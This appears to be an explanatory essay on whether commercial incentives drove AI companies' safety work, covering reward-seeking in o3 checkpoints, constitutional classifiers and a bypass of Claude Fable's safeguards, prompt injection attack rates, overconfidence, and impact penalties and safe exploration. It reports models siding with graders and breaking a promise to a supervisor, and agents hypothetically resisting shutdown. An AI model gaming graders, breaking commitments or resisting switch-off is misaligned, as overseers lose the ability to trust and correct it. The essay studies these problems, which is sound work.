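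Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models had learned about their graders. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, these said that the grader rewards one way of writing a loop in code while users prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If $f$ is one of the two coding styles, $G$ is what the grader rewards and $D$ is what the other party wants, the measure of reward-seeking is

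$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

The first term is how often the model uses style $f$ when the grader supposedly rewards it, and the second is how often it does so when the grader supposedly rewards the opposite. A model that ignores its grader has a gap near zero or below. In a check of the method, the average gap for an open-weight OpenAI model rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after another organisation trained it to cheat on tests.

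The researchers then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions sided more with the grader, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the invented documents said that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. When the documents said the opposite, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

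These versions had no safety training, so the numbers don't describe the o3 that customers used. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations. Both sets of documents made the early version keep its promise more often than before, probably because they contained so much about honesty. None of this explains why the gap in the promise test grew from 16 points to 78 during training.

Commercial pressure could make reward-seeking worse. If a company chooses between models by test results or user ratings, a reward-seeking model will look the same as an honest one where the scores are accurate and better where they are wrong. User complaints may not help much. The usual remedy for reported bad behaviour is to train against it, and Højmark and colleagues warn that this may teach the model only what graders reward in that setting. The complaints would then stop, and the company would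 have little commercial reason to keep looking for the problem.

OpenAI did look for the fault, and published the results with an outside organisation. It may have considered the expense worthwhile for the sake of its reputation, for early warning about future products, or because its researchers were concerned about the problem. The study cannot show which of these reasons mattered, but customer demand is an unlikely one, since no customer could have seen the fault.

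## Which kinds of robustness companies paid for

In the 2016 list, robustness meant behaving acceptably in conditions unlike the training data. The word now covers at least four problems. They hurt different people if unsolved, so a company may have much more reason to pay for work on one than on another.

An insurer that uses AI to assess claims for damaged cars could face four kinds of robustness problem. The first is the one on the 2016 list. If the software learned from photographs of cars and a customer sends a photograph of a boat, it should detect that the picture is unlike its training data. The second is adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors. A fraudster might alter a photograph so slightly that a person would see no change, but the software reports a wreck instead of a scratched door. The third is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what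 its developer trained it to refuse. A visitor to the insurer's website might use one to get its chatbot to explain how to make a poison. The fourth is prompt injection, in which a document sent in by a customer could contain hidden instructions for an AI agent to send other customers' records to a stranger.

The boat, the faked wreck and the leaked records all cost the insurer money, but the poison recipe harms the person who is poisoned. If the claim is right, jailbreaks should matter to developers mainly because of reputation and regulation, while the other three problems should matter as soon as customers use products exposed to them.

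### The boom in research on altered images

Adversarial examples dominated the early research. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of science that groups papers by how they cite one another. They searched it for phrases such as "adversarial example" and "safe exploration", and found 42 clusters in which at least 5 per cent of papers used one of the phrases and at least half concerned AI. They narrowed these to 13 by reading titles, then to eight by reading a random sample of titles and abstracts from each. The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers in total.

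Three of the eight clusters dealt with robustness. The largest, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about creating adversarial examples and defending against them. Another, with 967 papers, covered adversarial examples together with other attacks, such as tampering with training data. The third, with 781 papers, covered ways of testing and verifying systems. The clusters contained almost no papers from before 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that invisible changes to an image could make a classifier label a school bus an ostrich. A second influential paper followed in 2015, and the number of publications began to rise sharply around 2017.

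The three clusters on reward learning, which includes learning from human feedback, had 2,252, 1,352 and 435 papers, about two-thirds of the robustness total. Most of this work was about robots, and it had grown more steadily. Toner and Acharya thought much of it had aims other than safety, such as making robots respond better to individual users. But by 2022, OpenAI was selling language models trained with human feedback.

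The choice of search terms also affected the result. Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the phrase in many areas of machine learning, so their counts do not measure how much work the 2016 problem itself received. ETO's later study, *Who cares about trust?*, found 18 clusters on trustworthy AI, with 29,858 articles over five years. Nearly all the clusters were growing fast, and robustness was among the most common themes. Because the study started from different search terms, the difference between the two totals does not measure growth.

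Customer demand does not explain the boom of 2017 well, because few products on sale then probably faced attackers who altered images pixel by pixel. Progress was easy to measure, which probably helped. A researcher could alter a public collection of images, count the errors and publish a score for others to beat. Toner and Acharya suggested that the topic's prestige might have led researchers to neglect related problems.

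The claim is about what companies spent, so this doesn't refute it. University researchers may well have written most of the papers, but Toner and Acharya divided them by region, not by employer, and three Google researchers wrote the 2015 paper. Still, the size of this literature isn't evidence that companies paid for robustness.

### Stopping chatbots from breaking their rules

Company spending is easier to see in defences against jailbreaks. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI systems that monitor conversations with its Claude models and block dangerous ones, such as those seeking help with chemical weapons. Anthropic writes rules about what to allow (such as college chemistry homework) and what to block, has a model generate example conversations from the rules, and trains the classifiers on those examples.

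Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by human testers, but refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing to run. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent in automated tests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it added 23.7 per cent to the computing required and raised refusals on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

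In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote that the extra computing and the refusals had made the system less practical to deploy. Their first change was to have one classifier read each answer together with the question. This roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses but took 50 per cent more computing to run.

To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one. If the cheap classifier costs $c_1$ per conversation, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ of conversations goes on to the second check, the average cost is

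$$C = c_1 + f c_2.$$

In one version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10 per cent of conversations to it. If $c_2$ is the compute the second classifier uses per conversation, the average was therefore about $0.43\,c_2$, less than half of what checking everything with the second classifier would use. More false alarms were also acceptable from the first classifier, because a flag led to a second check rather than a refusal.

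The final version begins with an even cheaper check, a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of internal numbers, $\psi$. The probe estimates the probability of harm as

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}\psi + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. This costs almost nothing, because the language model has already computed $\psi$. Training averages the probe's scores over neighbouring words, so that one odd word is not enough to flag an answer.

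The whole system adds about 1 per cent to computing costs. In a month of testing on real traffic, it flagged 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. Human testers made 198,000 attempts to break it over more than 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, which would work on most questions in a dangerous field. This is good evidence but not a guarantee, since experts outside the paid testing programme had broken an earlier two-stage version.

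None of this improves the answers that customers get. Usefulness to customers explains why Anthropic worked to reduce the classifiers' computing overhead from 23.7 per cent to 1 per cent, but not why it wanted the classifiers.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted many more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Fable's classifiers detect a risky request, a weaker model answers it. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before the launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless.

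In biology, Anthropic blocked almost everything at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. The company knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions, but waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the general release by weeks or months, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, called the switch to a weaker model the core reason it could release Fable at all, according to Financial Express' *What is Claude Fable 5?*.

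A safeguard that makes a product worse can still be worth a lot of money if the company would not sell the product without it. This commercial incentive is indirect. It depends on the company's belief that releasing the product without the safeguard would be unacceptable, whether because of its own values, its reputation or the likely reaction of governments.

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, which suggests that the bypass had added little danger. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, and regulation is the obvious explanation. The classifier blocked the technique in over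 99 per cent of cases but caused more false alarms in routine coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

Meanwhile, customers were pushing for fewer interventions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. In August Anthropic cut switches to a weaker model on biology questions by about 85 per cent. In November Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than the previous version, with safeguards that Anthropic called equally robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

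Safeguards can also protect a company's own market. Anthropic originally planned for Fable to secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be developing advanced language models. Understanding AI inferred that the company was worried about competitors. After protests, Anthropic made the restriction visible and admitted to Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Money spent on blocking such requests is hard to count as investment in the safety problems on the 2016 list.

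The export controls cannot explain why Anthropic began this work, because it published the first classifiers 16 months earlier. It may have expected regulation, or wanted to avoid being the company whose model helped someone build a weapon. Its safety policy also ties such classifiers to models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. A company can adopt such a policy out of conviction or to protect its reputation, and the spending would look the same. OpenAI has also accepted limits on what its models will do. It adjusted which high-risk requests the GPT-6.2 models refuse after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

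### Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

Prompt injection fits the claim much better. The victim is usually the customer, whose agent might leak private files, delete data or send money to a stranger. The danger also grew as products developed from chatbots into agents. A chatbot that only answers its user reads little text from other people, but an agent that uses a web browser may find hostile instructions in any page or advertisement, and it can act on them by clicking buttons, filling in forms and downloading files.

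VentureBeat reported that developers had known about the risk for years but nobody had quantified it. In February 2026 Anthropic published success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 per cent of the time. Safeguards reduced the latter figure to 57.1 per cent.

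The figures had improved by July, when Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The attackers could adapt their methods and had 200 attempts at each scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in browsing. The table covers runs in which the models reasoned before acting. It gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

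| Setting | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The safeguards include probes that check incoming material for planted instructions. During browsing, a classifier also blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

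A low rate per attempt can still leave a customer exposed. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.0056$ and $k = 200$, that comes to 67 per cent, or about 27 of the 40 coding scenarios. The attackers succeeded in only 13, so the weaknesses must be concentrated in certain scenarios. A customer whose work resembles one of those scenarios faces a much higher risk than the average.

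These gains probably required work aimed at prompt injection, because more capable models are not automatically harder to hijack. In the browsing test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7 per cent of the time against the highly capable Mythos 5 and 0.93 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5.

Anthropic also uses the results to compare itself with competitors. On a set of 1,130 attacks compiled with the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 per cent chance of success against Opus 5 and a 20.0 per cent chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison itself and tested its own models without added safeguards. Publishing it makes sense if customers choose agents partly for their security. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-5.5, with one section on known attacks against the model's connections to other services. The limited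 disclosure is weak evidence of how much OpenAI spends on the problem.

The remaining risk limits what companies can sell. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Willison (2026) thought that training models against these attacks had made the attacks much harder to carry out, but still advised against deploying systems where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. As long as customers follow such advice, developers have a financial reason to keep working on the problem. Third parties benefit too, because an agent that ignores planted instructions is less likely to leak their data.

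### Knowing when a system is out of its depth

The other half of the 2016 problem was getting a system to recognise when it is performing badly. Companies have made much more visible progress on performing well, which general model improvements also help with. Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but made slightly more false factual claims.

The problem persists in stronger models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted by thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise in which teams of experts used the model for research. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it was "poorly calibrated" about novelty and tended to overestimate how new minor variations on existing work were.

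The slow progress counts against the claim, because customers benefit from a system that indicates when its answers are unreliable, as the complaints about Opus 5's overconfidence showed. Lack of demand is therefore unlikely to explain it.

Part of the difficulty may lie in how developers score answers. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with any chance of being right does better on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead costs $t$ points, a guess with probability $p$ of being right pays only when

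$$p > \frac{t}{1+t}.$$

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. But this works only if the grader knows the right answer. When people grade by impression, a confident mistake may score well. Simply rewarding expressions of doubt can produce the needless hedging that OpenAI found in InstructGPT.

Anthropic measures overconfidence. Before publishing the Opus 5 card, it used Mythos 5 to check a draft against internal records. The review found that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the text and said it planned to develop new ways of measuring overconfidence.

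## Side effects and safe exploration before AI agents were sold

Companies worked on side effects and safe exploration, but sustained investment stayed small. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. DeepMind published tests for both problems in 2017 and then two methods for reducing side effects. OpenAI released a set of safe exploration tests in 2019, and Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research wrote a paper on side effects with two academics in 2020. The published company work came from a few researchers, used small simulated worlds, and did not grow the way work on human feedback did.

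### The choice of baseline

Amodei and colleagues had suggested penalising an agent for its overall impact on its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split such a penalty into two parts. The baseline is the state of the world to compare with, and the deviation measure is a number for how far the actual state differs from it. At each step the agent then receives

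$$r - \lambda\, d(s; s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the actual state, $s'$ is the baseline, $d$ is the deviation measure and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

The obvious baseline is the state in which the agent started, but this gives the agent a reason to resist every change, including changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues called this interference and demonstrated it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal elsewhere. The agent can't bring the sushi back once the customer has eaten it, so it takes the dish off the belt first.

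Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never did anything solves the sushi problem, because the customer eats in that world too. But it creates another problem, which Krakovna and colleagues called offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt so that it breaks, to remove the deviation.

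Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, which is called the stepwise inaction baseline. If an agent has taken a vase off a moving belt, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Some actions, such as placing a vase on the belt, cause damage only later. The method therefore also simulates what would happen if the agent stopped right after its action, and compares that with what would have happened without the action.

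Krakovna and colleagues used a version of this baseline in 2018, but *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) described a fault in it. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. After that, the baseline includes a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The paper recommended comparing with inaction from the start instead.

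That brings back offsetting. One remedy is to keep rewarding the agent as long as the rescued vase stays intact. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans objected that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna said the choice of baseline was "still very much an open question".

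### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Impact is also hard to measure. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment, which measures how precisely an agent's actions determine what happens next. But a button that cuts off power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not.

Another option is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has to do one irreversible thing may as well do others. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead considers every state the world could be in and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

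$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of all states, and $R(s; x)$ is how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1.

For example, if all that matters in a room is whether each of two vases is intact or broken, the room has four possible states. An agent that has broken nothing can reach all of them. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it loses three states and the penalty is 0.75.

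Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures changes in what the agent could achieve instead of changes in which states it could reach. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals in addition to its task, and the agent pays for any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the reward as

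$$r(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|.$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the task reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals and $\lambda$ is again the weight of the penalty. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could still collect towards goal $i$ after that action, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing.

The auxiliary goals don't have to be goals anyone wants. In 2019 Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one small test five were enough. Their explanation is that goals overlap. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, probably including the one the designer forgot to write down.

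The formula penalises gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. If somebody is about to switch the agent off, hiding would increase its ability to achieve nearly every goal, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that. But Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that penalising all change can also hinder improvements that people want.

### Setting the weight

Suppose a robot can cross a room by a shortcut that breaks a vase, take a detour, or stay where it is. It has two auxiliary goals, and each route counts as one action. Breaking the vase reduces what the robot could earn on one goal from 1 to 0 and leaves the other unchanged, so the average impact is 0.5. The detour takes time and reduces both by 0.1, so its impact is 0.1. Staying put has no impact. The task reward is 0.7 for the shortcut, 0.5 for the detour, and 0 for staying put.

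With the penalty, the shortcut is worth $0.7 - 0.5\lambda$ and the detour $0.5 - 0.1\lambda$. The detour beats the shortcut when

$$0.5 - 0.1\lambda > 0.7 - 0.5\lambda, \quad \text{that is, when } \lambda > 0.5.$$

The robot does nothing when $\lambda > 5$, because staying put then scores higher than the detour ($0.5 - 0.1\lambda < 0$). It breaks the vase when $\lambda < 0.5$.

A designer who knew these numbers could easily choose a weight between 0.5 and 5. But the range depends on impacts that nobody knows in advance, and it can be much narrower. If the detour's impact were 0.35, only weights between about 1.33 and 1.43 would work. If it were 0.4, no weight would work, because the robot would take the shortcut at any weight below 1.4 and stay put at any weight above it. Lindner and colleagues expected this kind of problem wherever small actions have large and unpredictable consequences.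 Ordinary movement then has a high measured impact, and the penalty can't separate it from real damage.

On AXRP, Krakovna said the default procedure is to start with a high weight and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warned that the designer may skip over the right range. For example, if the detour's impact is 0.35 and the designer starts with a weight of 10 and keeps halving it, the robot stays put at 10, 5 and 2.5, then breaks the vase at 1.25. Krakovna thought designers would probably have to tune the weight in a simulation close to the real setting.

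The early experiments avoided some of this difficulty. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty and kept whichever did best on a score that included safety, which only the researchers could see. A designer who had such a score for a real office could train the robot on it directly and wouldn't need an impact penalty.

In the paper that Kamar co-wrote, as Lindner and colleagues describe it, the agent learns a separate penalty for side effects and reduces it as far as possible while staying close to its best performance on the task. In the vase example, the agent would take the detour if the designer were willing to give up 0.2 of the task reward. That amount is easier to choose than a penalty weight, but the agent still has to learn which effects are bad.

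### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Researchers first tested most of these ideas in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds laid out like a chessboard. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of them covering eight safety problems, including side effects and safe exploration. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score that measures how well the agent does what the designers want.

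In the side effects world, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses one point per step. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never retrieve it. A slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can push it back. The hidden score deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs of the time, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to collect the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score in the worlds where it differed from the reward. The researchers expected this because neither program had a way to guess what the reward left out.

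Impact penalties did better. In the box world, Krakovna and colleagues found in 2018 that an agent with no penalty put the box in the corner. So did an agent penalised for being unable to return to the baseline, because it could not restore the starting position by either route. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility behaved almost perfectly there. Combined with the stepwise baseline, these two penalties also passed the sushi and vase tests. In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested their own method in five gridworlds. The full version had a perfect model of each world and passed all five tests, but a version without such a model failed the one in which the agent should let itself be switched off.

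These worlds have at most a few dozen states, while SafeLife, which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley created in 2019, has billions. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread far. An agent moves through the grid and earns rewards for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns that do not affect the reward, and the side effect score measures how much the agent disturbed them.

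Turner and colleagues adapted attainable utility preservation to SafeLife in 2020. Their agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. This number, which was unrelated to the task, became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how its actions affected the number, then trained on the task with a penalty whose weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

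The table compares this agent with one trained on the task alone. The last column describes an agent with a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty | Simpler penalty, compared with attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
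| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The last row is the most impressive result because most real environments also change on their own. In the two middle tasks, the simpler penalty prevented more damage, though Turner and colleagues pointed out that this penalty measures almost the same thing as the side effect score when nothing else in the environment changes. They tested the agents in the same environments they had trained in, but the method still reduced side effects in further tests that used a new environment for every episode.

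The agent's behavior here also depended on the weight. In one task, the agent became more cautious at a final weight of 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at higher values.

### Safety Gym and constrained reinforcement learning

An impact penalty affects what an agent has learned by the end of training. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that their agent could still make serious mistakes during training, which is the problem safe exploration addresses.

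In November 2019 OpenAI published a set of tests for this problem, along with a paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted researchers to settle on constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer sets a limit on accidents instead of a price for them. An agent with behaviour $\pi$ should solve

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

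where $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_c$ is the expected cost of unsafe events and $d$ is the limit.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the difference between ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training. If the fine is too low, the car may earn more by driving recklessly. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training program raises the fine until the car meets that rate. In the vase example, the designer could set any impact limit from 0.1 up to just under 0.5 and get the detour without choosing a weight.

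Someone still has to define which events are unsafe. Safety Gym's simulator returns a cost whenever the robot touches a vase, while research on side effects deals with damage that nobody thought to specify. Ray and colleagues accepted that mistakes in the cost function could make an agent unsafe, and suggested learning costs from human data. They also expected costs to transfer well between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

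Safety Gym has 18 test environments, combining three simulated robots, three tasks and two difficulty levels. The robots have to reach a place, press a button or push a box without running into obstacles such as vases, pillars and moving objects. Ray and colleagues allowed 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode and compared five training methods. The table gives results for three of them, averaged over all 18 environments, as percentages of the result for PPO, an ordinary method.

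| Method | Reward | Amount over the safety limit | Unsafe events during all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores costs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPO with an adjustable fine | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The adjustable fine kept the robots close to the limit but cut their reward by three-quarters, and the four-legged robot earned essentially nothing. Constrained Policy Optimization, which Joshua Achiam and others had designed to respect limits throughout training, earned more but stayed far above the limit in most environments.

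Even the safest method in the table had about a quarter as many unsafe events during training as the method that ignored safety constraints. Ray and colleagues thought some unsafe events were unavoidable for standard methods, which have to keep experiencing them to learn about them. These events are harmless in a simulator, but a company could hardly train a robot this way around people.

### Who did the work

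Victoria Krakovna, Miljan Martic, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg co-wrote all three of the DeepMind papers described here. The overlap suggests a small group pursuing an interest, though the work had senior support because Legg co-founded the company. Their reasons weren't commercial. Leike and colleagues chose their tests with very powerful future systems in mind, and Krakovna told AXRP that many possible AI catastrophes could be seen as side effects. The papers are evidence against the strict version of the claim, that companies publish nothing without a product in view.

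Three researchers at Oregon State took the step from gridworlds to SafeLife in a 2020 paper. Their money came from a charitable fund, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency. One training run with the penalty took about eight hours on a graphics processor, compared with six without it, and a large company could have paid for the work many times over. In 2021 Krakovna still described SafeLife as the most complex environment in which anyone had tested an impact measure. She wanted to see a test in something like a realistic room with vases.

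OpenAI seems to have planned more work on safe exploration, since it advertised jobs in the area when it released Safety Gym. SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects, now labels the code an archive on its *safety-gym* page. This is weak evidence that the work stopped, because companies archive code for many reasons and researchers may continue with other tools.

Academic work continued. Achiam completed a doctorate at Berkeley in 2021 with the thesis *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, from the University of Toronto, surveys the field and introduces another benchmark, safe-control-gym, for methods from both control engineering and reinforcement learning. Lindner and colleagues worked at Swiss universities and research institutes. Robotics researchers have a lasting reason to study safe exploration, because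 their machines can hit people and break themselves.

Companies may have done more work on side effects and safe exploration than they published. Still, the pattern differs from that of human feedback, which OpenAI took from Atari games to a commercial product in five years.

### Why company investment stayed small

One explanation is that a company that solved the problem in these years would have had few customers for the solution. The language models then on sale mostly produced text, which can mislead or offend but doesn't directly damage objects or files. In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent that needlessly deletes files while removing a computer virus, but coding agents did comparable damage to paying customers only years later.

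Some companies did sell machines that act on the world, such as industrial robots. But a machine that does one job in one place can damage only a limited number of things, and its designers can list most of them. Krakovna and colleagues accepted that hand-written penalties can be enough in a narrow set of environments. A general solution becomes valuable when the same agent must work in thousands of places its designers have never seen.

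Companies also had little commercial reason to invest in safe exploration, because they had cheap substitutes for it. Ray and colleagues observed that simulators had made most of the successes of reinforcement learning possible, because an agent in a simulator can try anything. OpenAI suggested putting a barrier around a factory robot arm or switching it off when somebody comes near. OpenAI paid for Safety Gym because it expected these substitutes to fail as AI systems dealt more with people, whose behaviour is difficult to simulate. Chatbots did deal with people, but in human feedback training a reward model scores their answers, so customers don't see the bad answers they produce during training.

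The impact penalties also had technical faults unrelated to demand. Nearly all of the penalties compare an action with doing nothing, and in many jobs doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. The designer could instead compare actions with following the road, but would then need a different baseline for every job.

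The penalties also measure how much an agent changes its environment, but not whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagined an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. By 2021 Krakovna thought a useful measure of impact probably had to include some information about what people value. If so, part of the problem falls under research on learning human preferences, which companies were already funding for other reasons.

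Scale was another obstacle. Exact relative reachability considers every pair of states, so a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues said in 2018 that the exact method was impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld. Attainable utility preservation reduced this problem because it needed only one auxiliary goal in SafeLife. Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why one goal worked well there and more than two worked poorly.

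The commercial and technical explanations are hard to separate, because companies might have fixed some of the faults in impact penalties if they had had a reason to. They kept paying to improve reward models, which also had serious faults. But even a mediocre reward model made a chatbot more useful, whereas a robot with a mediocre impact penalty might stand still or take away someone's food. Turner and colleagues warned that competition might tempt developers to "cut corners" on safety where the penalty reduced performance.

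More money would probably have helped with scale and realistic tests, but it is less clear that it would have produced a good baseline, which Krakovna suspected might not exist. If a lack of demand was the main obstacle, companies should have begun to invest in general methods such as impact penalties once their agents could damage customers' property. If the technical faults mattered more, they should have turned instead to confirmation prompts, backups and restricted permissions, which don't require anyone to define impact.

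## Side effects and safe exploration once agents could damage users' files

By 2025 AI companies were selling coding agents, programs built on language models that read and change a customer's files and run commands. An agent that deletes the wrong folder while tidying up has caused a side effect in the sense of the 2016 list, and the person who loses the folder is a paying customer. The problem was the same as before, but solving it had become worth much more. If the claim is right, companies should then have started to work on it, at least where customers bore the damage.

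This case is a better test of commercial incentives than most, but an imperfect one, because language models also became much better at judging what a user would object to. The problem may therefore have become easier to solve at the same time as solving it became more valuable.

### From a locked container to customers' computers

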